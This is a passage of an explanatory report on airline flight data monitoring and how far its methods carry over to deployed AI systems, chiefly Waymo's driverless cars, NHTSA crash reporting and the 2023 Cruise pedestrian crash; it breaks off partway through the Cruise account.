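# Where the flight data monitoring analogy breaks down for deployed AI systems

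## How airline flight data monitoring works and what it assumes

Flight data monitoring is the routine analysis of data from ordinary airline flights. An airline compares the data with limits it set beforehand, counts how often its aircraft cross them, and changes its training, procedures or equipment where the counts point to a problem. Most of the flights it studies ended without incident. American airlines and regulators call the practice flight operational quality assurance, or FOQA.

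Deployed AI systems such as chatbots, software agents and driverless cars also produce detailed records. The companies that run them could in principle study those records as airlines do, continuously and before an accident. How far the comparison holds depends on what flight data monitoring needs to work. Much of that goes unstated in aviation, where thousands of similar flights a day are a normal part of the business.

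The US guidance is *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an advisory circular that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still lists as active. US airlines don't have to run a programme, but an airline that wants protection from FAA enforcement based on its own data must get its plan approved. In *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, a 2026 statement on the paperwork involved, the FAA counted 57 operators with programmes and four more awaiting approval. International rules make programmes mandatory for operators of aircraft above 27 tonnes, according to *Applying artificial neural networks for multidimensional anomaly detection* (Nichanian, Koch and Li, 2025).

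### From sensor to corrective action

Flight data monitoring uses recorded parameters. The FAA defines a parameter as a measurable variable that gives information about an aircraft system, the aircraft's position or its surroundings. Examples include airspeed, altitude, roll angle, flap position and engine temperature. Sensors measure most parameters once a second, and a unit on board formats the readings and passes them to a recorder. Airliners must carry a crash-proof flight data recorder. For routine monitoring, an airline can read that device or fit a quick access recorder, which has removable memory and in some versions stores more than 2,000 parameters.

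Maintenance staff collect the memory cards every 3 to 20 days, or a wireless link sends the data to the ground automatically. In 2004 the FAA reported that each aircraft produced about 7.2 megabytes per day. *Data-Driven Safety* (Oza and Stephens, 2021), which describes work at NASA, says a modern airliner records nearly a gigabyte per flight.

In the airline's safety office, software uses a data map for that type of aircraft to convert the binary stream into feet, knots and degrees, then searches it for events. An event occurs when recorded values cross limits that the airline set in advance. The FAA circular contains a sample table of about sixty events, each with a name, the parameters it needs and a formula. Some formulas are complete. The one for a rough runway or taxiway, for example, is a vertical acceleration above 1.3 g while the aircraft is on the ground and moving at less than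 100 knots. Most formulas give the threshold only as "x", and the airline has to fill it in from regulations, the aircraft's certified limits and its own manuals. A few thresholds follow from the aircraft's geometry, such as the limit on nose-up pitch at take-off, which depends on the angle at which the tail would hit the runway.

Once the software has listed the events, an analyst checks whether each one is genuine. A monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives meets about once a month to review the trends and recommend action, such as changing pilot training, revising a procedure, inspecting one aircraft or redesigning equipment. The airline logs the problem, the action and the outcome, and reviews the trends with the FAA at least once a quarter. If the same events keep occurring after the remedy, the FAA expects the airline to re-examine the root cause.

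### A worked example: approach speed

One entry in the FAA table, "Approach Speed High", detects an aircraft that comes in to land too fast. The yardstick is the reference landing speed, written VREF, which depends on the aircraft's weight. Below 1,000 feet above the runway, the event triggers when

airspeed > VREF + x knots

The FAA lets the airline choose the value of x. It also suggests splitting the event into three height bands (500 to 1,000 feet, 50 to 500 feet, and below 50 feet), so that an airline can treat the same excess differently as the aircraft nears the ground.

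Suppose an airline checks three flights using a single band and two severity levels. The FAA calls these event levels, meaning limits that sort deviations by size. In this example, with invented numbers, level 1 begins above VREF + 15 knots and level 2 above VREF + 25 knots.

| Flight | VREF (knots) | Highest airspeed below 1,000 ft (knots) | Excess (knots) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 134 | 143 | 9 | No event |
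| B | 140 | 158 | 18 | Level 1 |
| C | 130 | 158 | 28 | Level 2 |

Flights B and C reached the same airspeed, but Flight C was lighter, so its reference speed was lower and its excess was larger. Airspeed alone would not have distinguished the two flights, so the event definition also uses the aircraft's weight.

One fast approach tells the airline rather little. For finding the causes of systemic problems, the FAA writes, aggregate data have proved more valuable than the detailed record of a single flight. So the analyst counts. Say that in one year the airline has 42 valid events in 12,000 landings at one airport, and 18 valid events in 2,400 landings at another:

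- Busier airport: 42 ÷ 12,000 × 10,000 = 35 events per 10,000 landings
- Quieter airport: 18 ÷ 2,400 × 10,000 = 75 events per 10,000 landings

The quieter airport has less than half as many events as the busier one but more than twice the rate. Chance could account for part of the gap. The quieter airport's count of 18 has a standard error of about 4 (its square root), which gives a range of roughly 57 to 93 per 10,000, still well above the busier airport's 35.

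The analyst can now split the rate by aircraft type, runway or season. If only one type of aircraft comes in fast, the analyst would first look at the crews' training or the procedures for that type. When every type comes in fast, the cause may lie outside the airline, for instance in how local air traffic controllers handle arrivals, a possibility the FAA raises for unusually steep descents. The following year's rate will show whether the remedy worked, provided the airline hasn't changed x. If it lowers x from 15 to 10, the rate will jump even though its pilots fly exactly as before. The FAA warns that trend data become less useful when they mix old and new definitions.

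### False events and the gatekeeper

Crossing a limit does not prove that anything was wrong. In an instrument landing, the crew follows a localizer, a radio beam along the runway's centreline, and two events in the FAA table trigger when an aircraft strays too far left or right of it. At an airport with parallel runways, a crew may follow the beam for one runway and then sidestep to land on the other. The sensor correctly records a large deviation that crosses the limit, but the landing is normal. The FAA uses this case to explain event validation, the step in which someone decides whether an event is a true departure from normal operation.

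In the FAA's sample plan, the analyst first screens out faulty sensors and bad data. The monitoring team, which includes experienced pilots, then judges whether the remaining events are valid and whether they matter. A pilot who knows the airport should recognise a sidestep easily. The airline removes the resulting false event from its trend database, because otherwise every sidestep would raise the event rate.

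Sometimes only the crew can explain a recording, but the analyst does not know who they were because the software hides anything that could identify them. Only the gatekeeper, typically a line captain from the pilots' association, can link a recording to a flight or crew member, and nobody may follow up with a pilot without the gatekeeper's agreement. Under the sample plan, the airline must finish its preliminary review within seven business days of receiving the data. It then permanently removes whatever ties the record to a particular flight, date or crew, so the crew can no longer be identified and asked about it. The plan also prohibits disciplining pilots on the basis of the data, and US law adds some protection.

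The crew's account matters because flight data show what happened but often not why. Flight C's 28 knots of excess speed would look much the same whether the crew misjudged the descent or kept the speed up at a controller's request. *CAP 739* (2013), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, includes crew debriefs and a check against safety reports among the steps for interpreting an event. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite describe how airlines combine recorded events with pilots' written reports, which add a subjective assessment that sensors cannot supply.

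### Limits, distributions and outliers

The FAA calls the counting of limit crossings exceedance analysis. In its example, the software flags every bank of more than 45 degrees to track trends, and the team may investigate a bank of 60 degrees individually. The circular also describes statistical analysis, which uses data from all flights, whether or not they crossed a limit. This analysis can use routine operational measurements, each of which records one chosen parameter at a predefined point on every flight. An airline might plot the distribution of the highest airspeed on final approach and track its mean and spread from month to month.

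The two techniques can differ greatly in how clearly they show a slow drift. Assume, again with invented numbers, that the excess over VREF at a small airport follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 knots and a standard deviation of 3. About 4 landings in 10,000 will then exceed the 15-knot limit. If the mean creeps up to 7 knots, about 38 in 10,000 will, a ninefold increase in risk as measured by the event rate. An airline with only 500 landings a year there would go from one event every five years or so to about two a year, and in any single year after the increase it might well see one or none. But the average of 500 measurements has a standard error of about 0.13 knots, so a two-knot shift in that average would be unmistakable.

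Even with statistical analysis, the airline has to judge which parameter to measure and when a shift becomes worrying.

Aviation researchers have also developed anomaly detection methods that need no preset limits. *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes one that groups flights by their similarity across many parameters at once and flags those that fit no group. The method assumes that most flights share common patterns. The user chooses what percentage of the data to flag, so the software always finds some outliers, and safety experts then review them to see which, if any, reveal a risk.

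The argument for this extra work is that exceedances find only the problems somebody thought of. Oza and Stephens call them effective for known safety issues but not designed to look for unknown ones. They find statistical anomalies, set aside the known problems, and have experts sort the rest into new hazards and false alarms. The weak point is the false alarms, because a stricter definition of "unusual" reduces them but also misses more of the real hazards.

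At Tenerife South airport, where a nearby volcano can produce sudden headwinds close to the runway, Nichanian and colleagues sorted 1,332 approaches by how the headwind changed over the last 1,000 feet. They found 88 flights with abrupt wind shifts, where the airline's own analysis had found 27. An exceedance search can miss such a flight if the crew corrects in time to stay within every limit. The test was easy, though, because the researchers knew beforehand that the airport had a wind problem, clustered the flights on headwind alone, and picked out the relevant groups themselves using the standard definition of wind shear. They also report that few airlines routinely use machine-learning methods of this kind.

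### Six conditions

The approach speed example works because several things are true of airlines at the same time. Six of them matter to anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere:

1. *A complete standard record.* Every flight has to yield the same parameters in the same units, because the software cannot detect an event from a value that no recorder stored.
2. *Limits written in advance.* Without a fixed x the software has nothing to search for, and this year's count means nothing beside last year's.
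3. *Danger visible in the record.* The recorded values have to include precursors, conditions that tend to come before harm and that an analyst can count even when no harm follows, or else a clean record is no reassurance.
4. *A countable denominator.* The airline needs to know how many comparable landings lie behind its events, since the raw counts of 42 and 18 pointed to the wrong airport.
5. *An operator who holds the data and can act.* Whoever sees the trend must be able to retrain crews or change procedures, because analysis alone makes no flight safer.
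6. *Protection of the data.* Pilots who expect punishment have every reason to resist the recording and to keep their explanations to themselves.

Aviation does not fully meet all of these assumptions. The FAA notes, for example, that a wrong trim setting normally triggers the take-off warning in the cockpit, but some aircraft do not record trim, so an airline's software may miss that cause. Clustering methods let an airline find unusual flights without preset limits, but they rely more heavily on the other assumptions, because outliers stand out when most other flights are alike and every flight has the same measurements. Having the data also does not guarantee that an airline will act on it, and the FAA reserves the right to withdraw approval from one that sees an adverse trend and makes too little effort to correct it.

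Danger is visible in flight data mainly because an aircraft's physical state (its speed, height and attitude) largely determines whether it can land safely, and sensors measure all three. Precursors can also appear earlier in a flight. Oza and Stephens give the example of speed at the start of the descent, where it may be possible to find a threshold above which an over-fast approach becomes unacceptably likely. The search for that threshold has a clear target because everyone already agrees which outcome to avoid and how to recognise it in the data.

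### Crash recorders and routine monitoring

Researchers have already applied aviation recording to robots and AI, but most of their proposals are modelled on the crash recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Winfield and Jirotka with the "ethical black box", a device that stores a robot's data, including the internal states of the component that governs its ethical choices, so that an investigator can find out why it made a wrong decision. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the design in more detail. The box would log sensor inputs, commands to the motors and high-level decisions. Like the recorders in aircraft and cars, it would keep only the most recent data. A flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours, and the equivalent in a car as little as 30 seconds. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned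 the idea into a draft open standard, meant to support the investigation of accidents and near misses.

More recent proposals concern AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers store complete logs of an agent's inputs and outputs for a default period, and for longer if an incident needs further investigation. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) addresses who controls the log. People can trust a flight recorder because a party other than the airline built and sealed it and an independent investigator opens it, whereas an agent's log is more like a logbook that the crew keeps for itself. The paper proposes pairing the log with measurements from secure hardware that the operator did not make. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" for investigating questions that follow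 an incident, such as what exactly the agent did and whether anyone could have altered the record. It also aims to detect changes between model versions, which brings it closer to routine monitoring than the other proposals.

Crash investigation and flight data monitoring use the same sensors and sometimes the same recorder. A crash investigator already knows that something went wrong and works backwards from it. This doesn't require preset limits or a count of total flights, and the last few hours of data are often enough. An airline's analyst starts with thousands of flights that landed safely and has to find the ones that deserve attention. If the recorder overwrote data before anyone collected it, the investigator might lose nothing, but the analyst could not track trends. People outside the airline control access to a crash recorder's data, while the airline reads its own monitoring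 data and a pilots' representative protects the pilots' names.

A sealed, tamper-proof log of everything an AI agent did would therefore largely provide a complete record, but would not by itself meet most of the other conditions. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its design patterns and gives accident investigation as its primary use. It also says that the designer must work out which ethical metrics to record, a difficulty that arises before any limits can be set. Airlines began with airspeed and altitude, which their aircraft already measured.

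## Waymo: continuous driving records inside a defined operating domain

Driverless cars are the closest thing in AI to an airline's aircraft. Like those aircraft, they measure their own speed and position continuously, and the company that runs a fleet can study the records of every trip. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at 4,488 vehicles.

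### Where the cars may drive

Waymo's cars can operate without a human driver only within their operating domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the company intends them to drive. Engineers usually call this the operational design domain. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. The version the DMV approved on 21 November 2025 consists of a written statement and a map, which Waymo attached to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

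A domain is more than a list of permitted ranges. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, separate the parameters and their ranges from the relations between them, such as the way a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a domain allows speeds up to 65 mph and rain up to 8 millimetres an hour, but also requires that

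speed ≤ 65 − 5 × rainfall

A car doing 60 mph in 6 millimetres of rain an hour is within both the speed range and the rainfall range. But the formula allows only 35 mph in that much rain, so the car is outside its operating domain.

Christensen and colleagues consider some of these relations almost impossible to define beforehand, for example where they depend on the weather. Their own method derives the domain from data instead. It compares a new set of conditions with recorded cases that lie inside the domain and combines the similarities:

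score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

Each a is the similarity to one recorded case, between 0 and 1. With two cases and similarities of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new conditions count as inside the domain if the score reaches a threshold, which the user calibrates on further known cases. Like the clustering methods that find unusual flights, this method needs comparable measurements for every case. A police officer's hand signal is harder to express as a number than rainfall is.

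Waymo can also respond quickly to a problem by narrowing the domain to exclude conditions its cars handle badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not cross, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA records that every affected vehicle had the interim update by the end of that day, which is probably faster than an airline could retrain its pilots.

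### Events an analyst could define

Each car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The record contains much more than police collect after an ordinary crash. Waymo uses it, for example, to estimate how much a collision changed a vehicle's speed. The change was below 1 mph in 41% of the crashes it reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

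An analyst could search these records for events much as an airline does. The table lists four possible events in the style of the FAA's sample list, with "x" for thresholds the company would have to choose.

| Event | Trigger | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Deceleration above x g | Motion sensors |
| Following too closely | Gap to the car ahead ÷ own speed below x seconds | Distance and speed sensors |
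| Running a red light | Car crosses the stop line while the signal is red | Map, and the software's reading of the signal |
| Leaving the domain | Position off the approved map, or weather beyond the limit | Positioning, map and weather data |

The second event divides the gap by speed for the same reason that an airline measures approach speed against VREF. A gap of 95 feet is one second of travel at 65 mph but about 2.6 seconds at 25 mph.

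Some of these events will be false in the aviation sense. Hard braking is the right response when a child runs into the road, so someone has to check what the car was reacting to. Engineers have no crew to ask, but they can reconstruct the scene and run the driving software through it. Waymo has done this with fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, to find out how many its software would have avoided.

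The red-light event depends on the driving software's own judgment, whereas approach speed comes from a sensor whose reading doesn't depend on what the pilot believes. The software decides from camera images whether the light is red, and the car acts on that decision. If the software mistakes a red light for a green one, its log will show the car crossing on green, and the check will find nothing. The images may still reveal the mistake if the company has kept them and a person or a different program reviews them.

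Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff in unusual situations. A cluster of requests from one junction could point to a problem that nobody had defined in advance, but only if the software detected something unusual.

### The injury figures

Waymo publishes its crash rates and updates them regularly. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with a human benchmark for the same areas:

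| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo column comes from crash reports that federal rules require the company to file. It includes crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. It excludes crashes in which the Waymo car was legally parked or made no contact with anything, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

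To calculate the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties by the miles people drove there, excluding freeways. They weighted the result towards the districts where Waymo drives most, since crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that is hit after 100 miles has the same record as those two cars, but would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

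The adjustment for unreported crashes affects the headline figure more. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo's researchers raised the injury benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles (3.77 × 0.68), and the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still shows an 82% reduction, which suggests that the adjustment doesn't explain the lower crash rate.

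The confidence intervals cover chance variation. Waymo calculates them with an exact Poisson method, which finds the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed number of crashes. A rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million miles is about 182 crashes, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78, far below the benchmark. For serious injuries, the percentages imply about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the 32% estimate, which Waymo says is hard to express as an interval. Waymo reports no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to show a significant difference.

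Outside researchers have reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the driverless companies' crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19.

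Teoh and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their judgements were subjective, and nearly all the reports had redacted passages. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes they included were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and beating it does not by itself make a car "safe". The results also do not carry over to other companies or to cities where Waymo does not yet operate.

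The choice of benchmark area can also affect the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco to be 35% below that of human drivers, while Waymo's own page shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different outcomes and periods, but the IIHS benchmark also included Oakland and other surrounding areas, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use.

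The larger difficulty for continuous monitoring is that injury crashes are outcomes rather than precursors. Waymo also pools its miles across all software versions, because splitting them would reduce statistical power. If one software release introduced a fault that rarely hurt anyone, the fault would barely change the injury crash total over 271 million miles. Both of the failures described below were of this kind.

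### Stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus pulled in its stop arm. Waymo identified the event through field monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which traces the fault to software released starting 20 August.

People outside the company were finding similar cases. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) recounts that NHTSA opened an investigation in October after video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo told the regulator that it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November,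 and it filed a recall in December.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Suppose the cars passed 10 buses illegally in the 12 school weeks before an update and 15 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the violations would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate fell from 0.83 to 0.5. If the fleet was also growing, the rate per car would have fallen further. NHTSA redacted its total, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. The best denominator would be the number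 of stopped buses the cars met, which Waymo could count from its own records. Waymo's point about citations is weaker evidence, because a violation can lead to a citation only if a police officer or camera catches it.

Here a limit could have been written beforehand, because traffic law prohibits passing a school bus whose red lights are flashing or whose stop arm is out. According to Reuters, the defect could cause cars to pass a bus after slowing or stopping. That suggests the software had often detected the bus, in which case the log contained the data an automatic check would need.

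### Closed freeway lanes

The first freeway failure happened in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone. Five more followed on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing them the next day and then restricted freeway driving in the city, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. On 18 May, seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped all freeway driving the following day and decided on a recall on 8 June, as American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports. From 16 June, it installed software meant to detect construction zones and keep the cars out, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

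The incidents began again after Waymo resumed freeway driving. Rivers reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, then three on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called its cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). Waymo extended the pause to the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

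Waymo then filed two recalls. The one for closed lanes had no permanent remedy by the end of November, so the company again kept its cars off freeways. The other followed a collision at an intersection where a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

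In Phoenix, Waymo's own review led to a restriction within weeks. Its response in the autumn is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether the company had identified all eight earlier incidents in its recall documents at the time or assembled the list afterwards. The nationwide pause came only after the regulator had acted and a video of the police encounter had spread online. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, so these incidents were the kind of harmless precursors that flight data monitoring exists to count. Waymo's published injury comparison excludes freeways, so it would have missed them even if someone had been hurt.

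A limit such as "car travelling in a closed lane" is easy to write, and it would have caught some of these events but perhaps not all. In its first freeway recall, Waymo gave two possible causes: the software had put avoiding other freeway hazards first, or it had failed to recognise the construction zone (The Washington Times, 2026). In the first case, the log may record the closure, and a check could find the event. In the second, the log would record a car driving normally in an open lane, so the check would need outside information, such as the road authority's schedule of closures. That might have worked in Phoenix, where the authorities had planned the construction in advance.

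In the police encounter, an obvious event such as "driving on the shoulder" would have flagged the car even if no analyst had thought to define "overtaking a rolling roadblock". Similarly, approach speed exposes a rushed landing whatever the cause. The collision at the intersection has no such simple measure, because a limit would have to specify how long an officer's signal stays valid once the car can no longer see the officer.

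The freeway incidents also came in batches, with five in one day in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area, and three in November. Different crews fly an airline's approaches, so one fast landing is weak evidence about the next. Waymo's cars share their software, so if it misreads a closure, every car that reaches that closure may make the same mistake. Seven incidents may therefore come from one fault. This possibility makes any confidence interval that treats the incidents as independent less reliable. It also means the first incident deserves more attention than an airline would give a single exceedance.

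### How far the six conditions hold

Waymo comes close to having a complete standard record. Its cars measure their own motion in the same way on every trip, and the company sees all of these measurements. Their record of their surroundings is less reliable because the driving software produces it. Outsiders see far less, mainly redacted crash reports.

*Limits written in advance* exist for braking, following distance, red lights, school buses and the edge of the operating domain. They are hardest to write when the right behaviour depends on what someone at the scene means, such as an officer directing traffic.

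Danger is visible in the driving record when it involves speed, distance or a broken traffic rule. But if the software doesn't recognise a lane closure, its log may contain no trace of the closure, so a clean log is less reassuring than clean flight data.

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which gives anyone the denominator needed to check its injury rate. No national rule requires companies to report driverless miles, so Teoh and colleagues had to leave other companies out of their rate comparison. Even Waymo's public figures give total miles rather than the number of stopped buses or closed lanes its cars encountered, which is needed to calculate how often they fail in those situations. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the federal crash data too poor to monitor driverless fleets continuously as they grow.

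Waymo best meets the condition of *an operator who holds the data and can act*. It can change the software or the operating domain across its whole fleet, and in the flood case it did so within a day. This power did not ensure that it stopped freeway driving during the autumn incidents. New California rules also let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

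*Protection of the data* means something different when the driver is software. Waymo's analysts need no gatekeeper between them and the driver, because there is no pilot who might withhold an explanation to protect a career. But the company itself has reasons to share no more than it must, since its records can lead to a recall, a citation under the same California rules or the loss of a permit.

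## Crash reports for driverless cars and the Cruise case of 2023

Waymo can study every mile its cars drive, but regulators see far less. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports collected under its 2021 Standing General Order. Companies must file these reports only after a defined event, whereas airline flight data monitoring is routine and doesn't depend on one.

### Which crashes companies must report

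The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to companies that the agency names on an attached list, and individual owners have no duty to report. The list had 106 companies in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive, so ordinary carmakers are on the list too.

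The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated car can be involved in a crash without hitting anything itself, for example if it brakes suddenly and two other cars collide as a result. The system must have been in use at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash.

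The company has five calendar days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also applies if any vehicle needed towing. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story it has not verified.

Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. They report crashes with less damage only if their car hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If a human driver bumps into a stationary Waymo car and does $600 of damage, nobody has to report it to NHTSA.

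Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but outside analysts would want them to look for patterns. Without the software version, for example, they can't check whether crashes increased after an update. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

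### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several duties:

| Situation | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days, update the following month if there is new information |
| Vehicle towed away, no other serious outcome | Report within five days | Same for automated driving; no report for driver assistance |
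| Minor crash of an automated car | Report every crash monthly | Report monthly only above the damage threshold or in the listed circumstances |
| Month without a reportable crash | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies connected with one crash | Each reports | Usually only one reports |

NHTSA defends the longer deadline by saying that companies had to keep staff available at weekends to meet the one-day limit, while the agency often took several days to follow up. It adds that most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, objected to the loss of tow-away reports for driver-assistance systems and argued that the government should be strengthening the programme.

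In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending the order for three more years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension but proposed changes. NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. The agency expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated cars a year, of which 2,810 would fall under the five-day rule.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is separately developing safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements could supply some of the limits that a crash-reporting rule lacks.

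### Crashes without miles, and near misses without crashes

Because companies need not report their mileage or fleet size to NHTSA, its crash counts cannot rank them. Suppose two companies have the following records, with invented numbers:

| Company | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 million | 2.0 |
| B | 12 | 3 million | 4.0 |

Company A has five times as many crashes but half the crash rate. The federal data would contain only the crash counts, 60 and 12. Company B would have the lower rate if it had driven more than 6 million miles, but a reader couldn't tell from the crash reports whether it had. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers about this problem and about differences in how companies learn of crashes. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears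 about more of them, while the makers of privately owned cars with driver assistance may never learn of a crash unless the owner tells them.

The order can still do what NHTSA designed it for, which is to identify individual crashes that deserve investigation. But it cannot do this for a fault that has not yet caused a crash. Imagine that a software fault makes cars pass stopped school buses illegally, and that 1 in 500 of these passes injures someone. The chance of getting through 100 passes without an injury is

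0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

So there is an 82% chance that the company would have 100 examples of the fault in its logs before it had to report an injury.

NHTSA can investigate incidents that involve no crash, but it has to learn about them from sources other than crash reports. In July 2026 its head told driverless car companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). Cars were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and the agency wanted solutions by the end of the month (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). If a car blocked an ambulance without hitting anything, a patient could die and the order would still not require a report.

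### The crash on 2 October 2023

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one dragged a pedestrian along the street. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators afterwards, and Cruise (2024) filed the findings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services. The investigators had access to all of Cruise's documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and the investigators did not interview the regulators.

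At about 9:29 pm, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

The car moved again because its software mistook the collision for an impact on the side of the car, as Cruise acknowledged when it released the findings. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a minor side impact, but it was dangerous here because a person was under the car.

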